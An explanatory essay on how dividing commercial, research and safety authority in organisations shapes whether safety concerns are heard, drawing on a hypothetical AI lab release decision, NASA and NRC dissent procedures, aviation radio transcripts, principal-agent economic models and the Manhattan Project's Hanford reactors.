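# How splitting commercial and research authority affects safety priorities in AI labs

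## What a split of authority is, and what it means for a concern to be heard

Large technical organisations often give commercial authority and research authority to different people. Commercial authority is the power to set budgets, prices, product plans and deadlines. In a government project, which sells nothing, whoever controls the funds and schedule holds the administrative equivalent. Research authority is the power to decide what the organisation investigates and builds, and how it uses its scientific staff and equipment. One person can hold both. Weapons projects, space agencies, aircraft makers, oil companies and frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models) have divided these powers in many ways.

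The split of authority matters for safety because a person who finds a technical fault can rarely fix it alone. A repair takes staff and money and often delays a release, and the people who control staff, budgets and release dates have other priorities.

### One fault under four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company is testing a model two weeks before its release. The model has a filter that should block requests for help with breaking into computer networks. The engineer finds that 9 of 50 attempts get past the filter when the request is spread over several messages. Nobody knows how many real users would try this. A proper repair would take about five weeks, the company has already told customers the release date, and a colleague thinks the fault is minor. The engineer writes a two-page report.

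Suppose first that one person runs both the business and the research. The engineer's report goes up the reporting line, the chain of superiors who direct, assess and promote a person, until it reaches that head. This can work very well, because the head knows what a delay would cost and what the fault might do, and can assign ten people to the repair the same afternoon without asking anyone. But the head also weighs the delay against the fault in private. Managers lower down who know how much the head wants to release on time may soften the report before passing it on. If the head decides to release, nobody else in the company has the standing to object, and the engineer may never learn whether the head decided because of the evidence or the schedule.

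In a lab that splits authority, product and research have separate heads who both answer to a chief executive. The engineer works for the head of research. If that head raises the fault, the head of product has to argue back, and the chief executive hears two accounts of the same problem. If the head of research would rather keep the engineers on the next model, the chief executive may hear nothing about the fault. The split helps the engineer when the two heads want different things, but much less when both want the release.

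A company can also create a technical authority, someone with the power to set technical and safety requirements and to grant or refuse exceptions to them. Say the company has a written rule that the filter must stop 98% of such attempts. If the model fails, the head of product needs a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting the requirement. This shifts the burden of persuasion from the engineer who wants to stop the release to the head of product, who must convince the technical authority to allow it. If the authority can refuse and keep to that refusal, it has a veto.

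The US space agency's governance handbook sets out this arrangement in detail. It separates programmatic authority, which covers cost and schedule, from the technical authorities for engineering, safety and health (NASA, 2020). The agency appoints and funds the technical authorities separately from the projects they oversee, and NASA (2013) traces them to the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A manager who wants to accept a safety risk needs the technical authorities' formal agreement. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or someone speaking for them, must also agree, but at the invented company nobody speaks for the public that the filter protects.

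This kind of veto has limits. Technical authority at NASA comes from the Administrator, who heads the whole agency, and higher management can overrule a decision on an exception. The handbook also treats adjusting requirements as a normal part of the work and sets a goal of greater "decision velocity", so the people who can refuse may feel some pressure to agree. A veto tied to written requirements is also most useful against faults that someone foresaw. For example, if the company's rule covered only single messages, the engineer would have no rule to cite.

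The last arrangement adds an outside certifier, whose judgement the company seeks before anyone uses the system. The certifier's staff have one less reason to stay silent because the company's managers don't control their promotions, but they still rely on the company for information. If the engineer's report is missing from the file, the certifier's testers have to find the fault themselves, perhaps in a few days and with less access. Much also depends on the certifier's powers, since some certifiers can stop a release and others can only publish an opinion. A company that pays for the review and chooses the reviewer can also respond to a bad verdict by looking for a more lenient reviewer next time.

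Organisations combine these arrangements. A lab with one dominant founder may still send its models to outside testers, and an agency with strong technical authorities may still have a single head who can overrule them.

### Research authority is not safety authority

We can't tell from any of the four arrangements who in the organisation wants to slow down. The head of research may want to move faster than the head of business. For example, a larger training run brings a chief scientist results but costs the finance chief money. A chief scientist may also prefer that engineers build the next model rather than repair a filter.

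OpenAI shows how poorly job titles predict a person's position. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that no lab should keep building ever larger models at maximum speed (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). On the same day, the company reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. So a head of research can ask for restraint while running a fast research effort.

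The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has reportedly been cautious too, but about money. Fortune (2026) relayed a newspaper report that Friar had warned colleagues that the company, which plans to spend up to $600 billion on computing by 2030, might have trouble paying for future computing contracts. Friar and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the claims in that report "ridiculous". Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions*, drawing on a different news report, described a clash with Altman that had shut Friar out of key discussions of infrastructure. A finance chief who wins an argument about whether revenue will cover the bills may slow the building of larger models without anyone having discussed their dangers, and might well want to release a finished model early for the income.

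The safety function should be distinguished from both. It consists of the people whose job is to find, assess and report risks, whether or not they have any power to act on them. In slides on its own system, NASA bases this distinction on funding. A lead safety officer paid by a project supports the technical authority process but does not hold technical authority. An AI lab can likewise employ a hundred safety researchers, all under the head of research, and leave the release decision entirely to other people.

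### The four stages of being heard

A concern is heard if it passes four stages:

1. Someone raises it.
2. It reaches a person who can act on it.
3. That person gives a reasoned answer.
4. The concern can change the decision.

A concern can be heard without the head agreeing with it. The engineer may be wrong about the filter, or right about the filter but wrong about how much it matters. If the head reruns the test, finds that the 9 successful attempts produced nothing an attacker could use, and releases the model on time, the head has still heard the concern.

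Research on aviation supports the view that a concern can be heard without the listener agreeing with it. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, studied transcripts of 45 crashes and near misses and found 172 moments at which someone spoke up about a hazard. They sorted the replies by what the listener did next. Good listeners acted on the concern, asked about it, added to it, or declined it for a reason. After birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, a controller offered the captain runways at the nearest airport. The captain answered "unable" and landed in the Hudson River. The controller learned from that answer that the aircraft could no longer reach those runways.

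People can respond to a concern without addressing it. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada 759 saw lights where they expected an empty runway and asked the controller to confirm their clearance. The controller confirmed it and added, correctly, that nobody else was on the runway, but did not ask about the lights. The crew had lined up with a taxiway full of waiting aircraft, and a pilot on the ground called out the mistake in time. Pandolfo and colleagues also describe "token listening", in which a person acknowledges a warning and does not act on it. In 1962 the crew of a South African airliner confirmed an instruction to descend to 3,500 feet, reported themselves still at 4,000, and hit another aircraft at that height. In an AI lab, token listening could be a manager thanking an engineer for a warning and opening a ticket, then releasing the model without acting on it.

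In one of the transcripts, from 1999, a United Airlines crew lost in fog after landing told the controller several times that they were on a runway. The controller told them to stand by and cleared another aircraft for take-off. That aircraft's crew declined to move until someone had established where the United aircraft was, and the controller began to ask the right questions only after they declined. The parallel with AI labs is loose, because a cockpit exchange lasts minutes and an argument over a release lasts weeks, but in both cases it helps if someone besides the first person to hear a concern can say no.

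Several agencies have written parts of this sequence into their rules. A NASA staff member who lodges a Formal Dissent must first establish with the other side which facts they agree on. The two then present their positions together to the next level of management. The dissenter also has an escalation route, a recognised way to take a concern past one's immediate superior, and can appeal all the way to the Administrator. Anyone who overrules a lower authority must explain the decision to the person who raised the issue. At the US Food and Drug Administration, a manager who decides against a recommendation must write a memo giving the reasons (Harrison, 2018, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*).

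Such rules mainly help ensure that a concern gets a reasoned answer. It is harder to establish whether the concern could have changed the decision, because a manager can write an excellent memo about a matter settled weeks before. It helps to ask whether the person who answered had the power to delay the decision, whether the answer came before the lab committed itself, and whether a concern raised the same way has ever changed a decision.

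The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows how a programme for formal dissent can meet the earlier stages without meeting the last. In its directive on the programme, the NRC (1999) undertook to let employees state a differing opinion, have managers hear and consider it, and keep the dissenter informed. Harrison, who reviewed the programme for the agency, found that interviewees widely agreed the NRC would keep it even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because the agency values giving staff a formal reply. That is a decent reason to run a programme, but a programme that never changed a decision would still fail the last stage.

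The programme's users report mixed experiences. The NRC (2014) counted 28 formal dissents in about ten years and surveyed the 12 dissenters who still worked there. All nine who replied said that managers had heard their views, and seven said that managers had fully considered them. The survey excluded people who had left, who were perhaps the unhappiest. Utility Dive later reported on an internal study in which everyone who answered a 2016 survey of the programme's users felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. Experiences like these affect whether other staff speak up. In the agency-wide survey that the NRC cited in 2014, 18% of staff worried that using the programme could affect their careers, and another 46% were unsure.

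### What past cases can and cannot show

Most of what we know about ignored warnings comes from accidents, because an accident brings an inquiry with the power to collect memos and question witnesses. When a manager listens to a warning and no accident follows, there is usually no inquiry and often no record. Cockpit voice recorders, for example, keep only the last 30 minutes to two hours of sound and record over the rest in normal operation. Pandolfo and colleagues partly got around this by using radio recordings, and a third of their cases ended with no deaths and no damage, but they still left out unremarkable flights.

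Offices have the same gap. Harrison concluded that the number of disagreements NRC staff settle in ordinary work "is not measurable", and that the count of formal dissents can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Ten dissents in a year might mean that staff trust the system or that they can no longer settle disagreements by talking.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an agency makes 1,000 launches. Engineers object before 200 of them, and managers overrule 150 of the objections and delay the other 50 launches. Three launches end in disaster, all after an overruled objection. A reader of the three inquiries sees an ignored warning every time, but the other 147 launches that went ahead despite an objection did not end in disaster. The risk after an overruled objection was therefore 2%, which may be far too high for a crewed launch, compared with zero for the other 850 launches. A reader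 can't work out either figure from the three inquiries alone, or tell how many of the 50 delayed launches would have gone well without the delay.

There are also few accidents to learn from, even in industries such as aviation and nuclear power that investigate them in great detail, as the National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) notes. The same ones come up repeatedly. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, a paper on measuring how people respond to concerns, begins with the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) observes that organisations with so little evidence have to balance agreeing on an interpretation against getting it right. An account of an accident that everybody accepts may still have the cause wrong.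 Success also misleads, because a company that took a large gamble and won is still there to study, and its habits can look like good management.

Besides structure, a submarine programme and a space programme differ in budget, secrecy, physics and how often they have repeated the same operation, and any of these could explain why one has a better safety record. Comparing one organisation before and after a reorganisation removes some of these differences. But reorganisations often follow disasters, when the organisation also gets new leaders, new money and public attention, which could themselves affect safety.

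Knowing how an event ended can also make that ending seem to have been more likely. In experiments first published in 1975, Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a war between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Others, whose account ended by reporting a British victory, gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome gave it a higher probability than those who weren't, by 10.8 percentage points on average, even when the report was false. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory thought it quite relevant that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, more so than students who read of a Gurka victory.

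Replications of the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports a separate experiment in which estimates averaged about 61% when people judged with hindsight and 50% when they tried to judge without it. The size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction is a good reason to be careful with any memo that an inquiry later made famous.

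The safest evidence is what people wrote before they knew the outcome. If the hypothetical model were released and criminals used it to break into a hospital, the engineer's two pages would look like a plain warning. But at the time, the engineer reported 9 failures in 50 attempts, said it was unknown how many users might try the trick, and noted that a colleague thought the problem was minor. To judge the manager who read those pages fairly, we would also need to see the other reports the manager received that week.

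## Economic models of who should decide and who should report

Accident records leave many questions open, so it helps to have a separate theory of how splitting authority should affect an organisation. Since the 1970s, economists have studied this with simple mathematical models in which an employer who knows less than the employees chooses what to pay them for, whose advice to take and who decides. The models describe firms in general and omit most of what distinguishes one organisation from another, but each isolates a reason a concern might go unheard. The worked examples here use invented numbers.

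### Paying one person for two tasks

Suppose a manager at an AI company has to raise revenue and also find faults in the product. The company can measure revenue but has no good measure of fault-finding, because a year without reported problems may mean that the manager was careful, was lucky, or didn't look.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) begin *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on total effort. Workers don't mind working up to a point, so they need extra pay only for effort beyond it.

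Suppose a manager puts effort e1 into revenue and e2 into risk, at a personal cost of (e1 + e2 − 4)²/2. This cost is lowest when total effort is four units, so a manager on a fixed salary supplies four units without extra reward. The manager doesn't care how they are divided and will follow an instruction to spend two on each task.

Now the company adds a bonus of 1 for each unit of revenue effort, so the manager maximises e1 − (e1 + e2 − 4)²/2. An extra unit of either kind of effort adds the same burden, e1 + e2 − 4, but only revenue effort earns the bonus. The manager therefore stops the risk work and raises revenue effort until the burden of another unit equals 1, which gives e1 = 5 and e2 = 0. Total effort rises from 4 to 5. Shrinking the bonus doesn't restore the risk work. At 0.1 per unit, the manager supplies 4.1 units of revenue effort and still none on risk.

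Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless without some task that nobody can measure, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure the other task. Even when both tasks can be measured, paying for both is difficult because the two rates have to match, or the worker will put all their effort into the better-paid task. A bonus for each fault reported would also encourage people to report trivial faults.

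The other solution is to divide the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers with many small tasks and find that each task should belong to only one of them. One worker should take all the hard-to-measure tasks, with weaker bonuses and less strenuous work, and the other should take the rest. In the example, a revenue manager with the bonus supplies five units of revenue effort, and a risk manager on a fixed salary supplies four units of risk effort. Two managers on fixed salaries who each split their time would together supply four of each, so dividing the job adds one unit of revenue effort without reducing risk effort.

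This is a good economic argument for a safety function with its own staff and pay. It also suggests limiting how much safety staff gain from product releases. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should limit side activities most strictly where performance is hard to measure, because removing a temptation can substitute for a reward. A risk manager who receives a share of the product bonus is again tempted to favor the product. Company shares may have the same effect, though more weakly, if delaying a release lowers their price.

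The paper's evidence comes from sales forces and restaurants and does not concern safety. Fast-food companies, for example, owned about 30% of their outlets and franchised the others. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned outlets typically had no explicit bonus. This pattern fits a model in which employees with strong sales bonuses would neglect the long-term value of the business.

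Holmstrom and Milgrom call their work on dividing jobs a "first pass". It assumes that an employer can group tasks freely, but they point out that a factory can't always assign quality and output to different workers. AI labs have the same problem, because the people who train an AI model make many small choices that affect its safety, and a separate risk manager can't take over all of those choices. The economic model also doesn't cover what happens after the risk manager finds a fault, when someone else still has to believe the report.

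### What an expert can credibly report

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information an expert conveys to a decider with different aims. Suppose a fault calls for a delay of between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. Only the expert knows the right length. If that length is θ on a scale from 0 to 1, the decider wants a delay of θ, and the expert, who is more cautious, wants θ + b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual delay and the one they wanted. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the decider can't check it.

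If b is 0.05, the expert wants a delay five days longer than the decider does. If the decider believed every report, an expert who saw a 30-day fault would report 35. The decider would learn to subtract five days, the expert would respond by adding ten, and exact numbers would soon carry no information. Rough categories would still be informative, because exaggerating by a whole category would produce a longer delay than the expert wants.

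The size of the categories follows from the expert's incentives. A decider who hears a category chooses its midpoint. At the boundary between two categories the expert must be indifferent between them, so the boundary plus b has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each category is longer than the one before by 4b. If the first has length L, then N categories fill the whole range when NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L must be positive, N categories are possible only if

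2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.01, seven categories give 0.84 and eight give 1.12, so the expert can send seven distinguishable messages. The expert can send three with b = 0.05 and only one with b = 0.25, in which case the decider learns nothing from the report.

For b = 0.05, the three categories run from 0 to 13 days, from 13 to 47, and from 47 to 100. The decider responds with delays of about 7, 30 and 73 days. The category for the worst faults is the widest because the decider has most reason to suspect exaggeration there. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) describes the same effect in managers who ask for investment, who are less credible when they recommend larger projects. An engineer with a reputation for worrying may therefore find it hardest to be precise about the worst faults.

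Much of a real safety report can be verified, unlike the talk in the model. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes such talk from evidence that an expert can withhold but not falsify, which economists also study. The engineer who got past the filter in 9 of 50 attempts has evidence of that kind, because anyone at the company can rerun the test. The engineer's opinion of how much the fault matters is closer to the unverifiable talk in the model.

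People also seem to be more honest than the model assumes. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory experiment in which only the "worker" knew which of four situations applied. In three of them the worker and the manager wanted the same project, and in the fourth their interests were opposed. Workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they conflicted, but their messages carried more information overall than the simplest theories predicted. A few managers who take messages at face value may be enough to explain this, because they give even calculating workers a reason to keep their messages meaningful. The limits of seven, three and one are probably too pessimistic for real offices, although reports in the experiment still got worse when interests diverged.

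### Letting the expert decide

If reports lose so much information, the decider could let the expert decide instead. Dessein (2002) compared the two options in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*. An expert who decides uses all of their knowledge but always chooses a point b away from the one the decider would prefer, so the decider's loss is b². With reports, the loss is the sum of the cubed category widths, divided by 12. For b = 0.05, the widths are 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, which gives a loss of about 0.016, compared with 0.0025 when the expert decides. Letting the expert decide therefore reduces the typical error from about 13 days to 5.

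| Preference gap b | Distinguishable messages | Decider's loss with reports | Decider's loss if the expert decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The decider does better by handing the decision to the expert until the gap between their preferences reaches about 0.29, or 29 days. Beyond that, the decider does better by ignoring the expert and choosing 50 days every time. Dessein's general rule is to delegate when the gap is small relative to the decider's uncertainty.

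Companies seldom give up a decision completely. Alonso and Matouschek find that a decider who can keep a promise often does best by promising to accept whatever the expert proposes up to some limit. In the example, the best limit is 95 days, which lowers the loss only slightly, from 0.0025 to 0.0023. The promise is hard to keep because delegated decision rights are "loaned, not owned", a phrase Alonso and Matouschek borrow from earlier work. An expert who expects the decider to step in may go back to exaggerating. This could happen with NASA's technical authorities, since the Administrator can overrule them.

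Dessein found that a decider who delegates a choice but keeps a veto usually ends up worse off than without the veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation* (Lubensky and Schmidbauer, 2016) explains why, using the example of a doctor who earns more by treating more. The patient can refuse the treatment but can't choose a different one, so the doctor distorts the diagnosis to avoid a refusal. The patient then gets too much treatment and also learns less, and the lost information can do more harm than the extra treatment. The paper strengthens Dessein's result in the setting he studied, but also shows that it reverses under other assumptions about which situations are likely.

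A board that can only approve or reject a launch, and that learns about the model from the head of research, is in much the same position as the patient. A technical authority with its own engineers and test data is not in that position, so these results are not an argument against giving it a veto.

The case for delegation also depends on the expert knowing more than the decider. If the expert knows no more, handing over the decision raises the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0858, because the expert adds a bias and no knowledge. If the expert has partial knowledge and can tell only which of nine equal bands a fault falls into, exaggerating by one band adds about 11 days, more than twice as many as the expert wants. The expert therefore reports honestly, and the decider loses only 0.001, which is less than if a perfectly informed expert decided. *Informational control and organizational design* gives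 a general version of this reversal, for a decider who can limit how precise the expert's information is. I would be wary of applying it to safety, where less precise tests might miss a rare and severe fault.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof list other conditions under which relying on reports can work better than delegating, for instance when the decider also has private information or doesn't know which way the expert leans. AI labs may well meet the second condition, since a head of research could favour either speed or caution. Under the experiment's payoffs, a manager should delegate fully if interests match more than 70% of the time, let the expert choose but rule out one project if they match between 52% and 70% of the time, and dictate the choice below that. Managers who delegated imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely. But many kept the decision and relied on reports,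 and how often they did so had no clear relation to how well interests matched.

Splitting decisions also makes coordination harder. A safety head who sets a 30-day delay may not know about customer contracts or which engineers another team needs next week. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, studies this problem in companies where each division's decisions must suit its own conditions and also fit with the other divisions' decisions. In the example with b = 0.05, delegation saves about 0.013, so a coordination loss larger than that outweighs the benefit. With b = 0.01, it saves only 0.003. When two people nearly agree, fairly small coordination problems are enough to make reporting the better choice.

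### Paying people to argue opposite sides

The reporting model assumes the expert already knows the answer, but finding faults takes work. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask whether an organisation should have one neutral investigator or two people who argue for opposing sides.

Suppose a lab has set a release date. There is a 50% chance of a strong reason to release earlier and, independently, a 50% chance of a serious fault that calls for a delay. A search for either one finds it 80% of the time if it is there, so each search succeeds 40% of the time overall. Searching takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of pay. The chief executive moves the date if only one of the two turns up, and keeps it if both or neither do. The lab can't see how hard anyone searched, so it pays the searchers according to the decision.

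A single investigator earns a bonus if the date moves. Searching on one side moves it 40% of the time, and searching on both sides moves it 48% of the time. The second search adds only eight percentage points because its evidence often cancels the evidence from the first. To make the second search worthwhile, the lab has to offer a bonus of 12.5, so it pays 6 on average for work that costs 2. If each search succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would be large enough.

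With two advocates, one earns a bonus if the date moves forward and the other if it moves back. Each earns the bonus 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 covers the cost of a search on average. The lab pays an average total of 2 for both searches.

Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their cause, but their opponent is looking for that evidence. A single investigator who has found both reasons can also earn the bonus by hiding one, and has no opponent looking for it. However, using advocates requires a chief executive who is willing to move the date in either direction, and evidence that the chief executive can check.

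Arguments between advocates also take time. In *Why a Group Needs a Leader*, Dessein finds that a single leader often makes better decisions than a majority vote, partly because members spend less time on self-serving discussion. Having someone other than the leader run the discussion may improve decisions further by protecting members' right to speak. A lab could try this by having the chief executive decide on a launch while someone else chairs the review.

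### Subordinates who disagree with the leader

A leader also depends on the people who carry out the decision. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a leader who chooses a project and a subordinate who carries it out. If the subordinate puts less effort into projects that look like mistakes, the leader has a reason to take evidence about the projects seriously.

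Suppose a leader values a successful immediate release at 12 and a successful release after repairs at 8. An immediate release succeeds 80% of the time after good test results and 50% of the time after bad ones. A repaired model succeeds 70% of the time in either case. With a like-minded subordinate, the leader releases immediately even after bad results, because the expected value is 6 (50% of 12), compared with 5.6 (70% of 8) for repairing the model first.

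If the subordinate is instead someone who prefers repairs, they work less hard on an immediate release, which lowers its chance of success by ten percentage points. After good results the leader still releases immediately. After bad results an immediate release is worth only 4.8, so the leader chooses repairs. The success rate rises from 50% to 70% after bad results but falls from 80% to 70% after good ones. The dissenting subordinate raises the overall success rate if bad results occur more than a third of the time.

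In the paper, too, dissent is most useful when uncertainty is high, and it reduces motivation. Dissent can also make orders more credible. A leader who has to keep a sceptical colleague working is less likely to order a release regardless of the test results, so staff who haven't seen those results can learn something from the order.

The leader in the example is better off with the like-minded subordinate after both good test results (9.6 against 8.4) and bad ones (6 against 5.6). So a leader who picks the team may not pick a dissenter, and a board or an owner may have to appoint one. Economists have looked for such effects in banks, among executives and risk officers who have some independence from the chief executive.

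### When the expert also gains from speed

All of these arrangements rely on somebody having a reason to care about risk. A head of research whose pay and reputation depend on the next model's test scores has the same incentives as the revenue manager. Because capability is easy to measure, the head of research puts five units of effort into it and none into risk. In that case, moving the safety staff from the product division to the research division gives them a boss who neglects risk for test scores instead of revenue. The multitask model favours giving responsibility for risk to a third manager, whose pay depends on neither.

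In the reporting model, the pattern reverses if the expert wants a shorter delay than the decider, and the categories get narrower as faults get more serious. If the two differ by five days, the categories run from 0 to 53 days, 53 to 87, and 87 to 100. The most reassuring message then covers everything from a trivial fault to one that needs seven weeks of repairs, so a careful chief executive should learn more from this expert's alarms than from the reassurances.

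If the chief executive and the head of research want the same speed, reports are perfectly accurate and it makes no difference which of them decides. But the model includes only the decider's loss, not the public's. If the public wants each delay to be 20 days longer, its loss is 0.04 whichever of the two decides. Reducing that loss requires a decider with different aims or an outside rule that changes what the two want.

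Failures of the advocates model are harder to notice. If both heads look for reasons to release early, nobody looks for a serious fault. A chief executive who thinks someone has searched and found nothing will put the chance of such a fault at about 17%, when it is still 50%.

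## General, scientists and contractor in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. It cost almost $2 billion and employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak. General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the project. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer worked for Groves and directed only one of several laboratories, though popular accounts often present the two as equal partners, with Groves running the organisation and Oppenheimer running the science.

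### Who held which powers

Groves picked Oppenheimer to lead the new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. OSTI's *LESLIE R. GROVES*, a US Energy Department page, calls this perhaps his most controversial decision, because Oppenheimer had never run anything and had left-wing associations. Groves and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a scientific adviser to the project, then put the terms in writing in *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943).

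Under the letter, Groves had "over-all executive responsibility" for the whole project and answered to a Military Policy Committee of senior officials. Oppenheimer was to run the scientific work so that the laboratory reached the committee's goals "at the earliest possible dates", and to keep Groves and Conant informed. He therefore had research authority over how Los Alamos pursued its goal but could not change it.

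The letter created two roughly equal posts at Los Alamos, and Groves held neither. A commanding officer, who reported directly to Groves, was responsible for soldiers, housing and guards, and Oppenheimer for the science.

| Who | What they controlled | Whom they answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | Money, sites, contractors, security and disputes among the others | Military Policy Committee |
| Oppenheimer | Scientific work at Los Alamos | Groves |
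| Commanding officer at Los Alamos | Soldiers, housing and guards | Groves |
| Arthur Compton's laboratory in Chicago | Reactor physics and early reactor designs | Groves |
| DuPont, a chemical company | Engineering, construction and operation of the reactors at Hanford, Washington | Groves, through a contract |

The committee above Groves seldom intervened. In an interview held by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves said he worked about sixteen hours a day on the project, while the committee's members had other jobs and left alone whatever was running smoothly. *Roosevelt's letter to Groves* (1943) addresses him as the person in charge of "all the development and manufacturing aspects" of the work.

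The scientists still had some bargaining power, because Groves needed them. He had planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, physicists whom Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, objected that a chain of command was a poor way to make scientific decisions, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. The letter promised that the staff would remain civilians until at least January 1944. Bacher joined on the condition that he would resign the day the laboratory became military, and the Army never made the change.

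### The spare tubes at Hanford

The Hanford reactors made plutonium, one of the project's two bomb materials. Inside a reactor, uranium atoms split and release neutrons, which split more atoms. The reaction continues only if each split leads, on average, to at least one more. Cooling water, aluminium and impurities all absorb neutrons, so the designers had only a small surplus of neutrons.

Physicists in Chicago, led by Eugene Wigner, designed a reactor with 1,500 fuel tubes arranged in a rough circle. DuPont's engineers built it with 2,004, about a third more, by adding tubes in the corners of the square block. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives the design power of the first such reactor as 250 megawatts.

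That reactor started up in late September 1944. When the operators raised the power to 9 megawatts, the reaction faded and stopped. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, suspected that a product of splitting uranium was decaying into something that absorbed neutrons. In *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, Wheeler recalled comparing the timing of the failure with a chart of atomic nuclei and finding that it fitted xenon-135, which absorbed neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any substance then known. DuPont made up for the lost neutrons by loading more fuel, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945 with 2,002 of its 2,004 tubes in use.

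Participants disagreed about the details of how DuPont came to add the extra tubes. In the familiar version, which Atomic Archive repeats, DuPont added them over the objections of scientists who thought the company too cautious. Alvin Weinberg, who worked for Wigner, remembered in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alvin M. Weinberg's Interview* that Chicago thought 1,500 tubes were enough but raised little objection to the rest. George Graves, DuPont's assistant technical director, considered part of the story a myth. In the museum's *George Graves's Interview*, he said that Chicago itself had asked for extra tubes when DuPont's chief engineer was refusing further changes. DuPont made the change and then insisted on keeping a 10% safety margin as well. A letter in Physics Today's *notes on hanford reactor start up* instead credits another DuPont manager, Hood Worthington,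 with requiring a margin of one-third. These memories date from four decades or more after the events, but in all of them DuPont insisted on a margin.

The change also met resistance inside DuPont, as Dale Babcock, a chemist at the company, described in the museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*. He and Wheeler had raised it at weekly meetings, where they were usually told it could wait. By the time they put it to the manufacturing managers, the factory was almost ready to ship the shield blocks that the tubes had to pass through, and drilling new holes at Hanford would have been impractical. The managers were only half convinced, but they agreed after learning that the change would take about a week. Babcock was unpopular with them for several weeks afterwards.

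Babcock and Wheeler argued that the reactor needed a reserve because small, unplanned losses of neutrons kept adding up. They did not predict the xenon problem, but spare capacity of this kind can help with faults that nobody has thought of, which gives it an advantage over a written safety requirement.

Wheeler and Babcock had come close to finding the real fault earlier. Wheeler had worried that a by-product might absorb neutrons, so they visited a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to check. The operators had not calibrated their instruments well enough to tell and seemed embarrassed about it. Babcock believed he had the rank to insist on better measurements, but he did not press them because he needed to stay on good terms with them. Better instruments might not have settled the question, since Compton later told Groves that temperature changes had hidden the effect at Oak Ridge.

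It is unclear how much the spare tubes mattered. Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director, says in the museum's *The Control Room* that the extra capacity "saved us". Babcock guessed that a reactor without it would still have made plutonium, perhaps 100 grams a day instead of 250.

### Why the company was more cautious than the physicists

DuPont's contract paid it a fee of one dollar for work that eventually cost about half a billion dollars. The government reimbursed its expenses and covered its losses, so the company didn't have to pay for spare reactor tubes or stand to profit from finishing early. DuPont had also insisted that its engineers keep their seniority and stay on its own pay scales, so their careers depended on DuPont rather than on Groves or the physicists.

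The physicists in Chicago were in more of a hurry. Several had fled Europe and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Weinberg recalled Wigner estimating, around Christmas 1943, that the Germans could have one within a year. Fermi and Wigner thought DuPont was losing time by machining parts too precisely, and Groves asked another scientist, Richard Tolman, to look into it. Tolman found that DuPont had already relaxed its standards in several places to save time, and recommended that it look for other places to do so.

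DuPont was also more cautious about public safety. The original plan put the pilot reactor in the Argonne Forest, about 20 miles west of central Chicago, and Compton considered the site safe. DuPont's managers found that 8,750 people lived within five miles. Wheeler told them an accident that vaporised the fuel could spread lethal radiation that far, so they moved the reactor to Oak Ridge. The move left nine months instead of eleven to practise plutonium separation before Hanford opened. Greenewalt expected hard feelings because DuPont had not consulted Compton, but Groves supported the move. DuPont was also protecting itself. Greenewalt did not want the company to operate the pilot plant because of the hazard and the liability.

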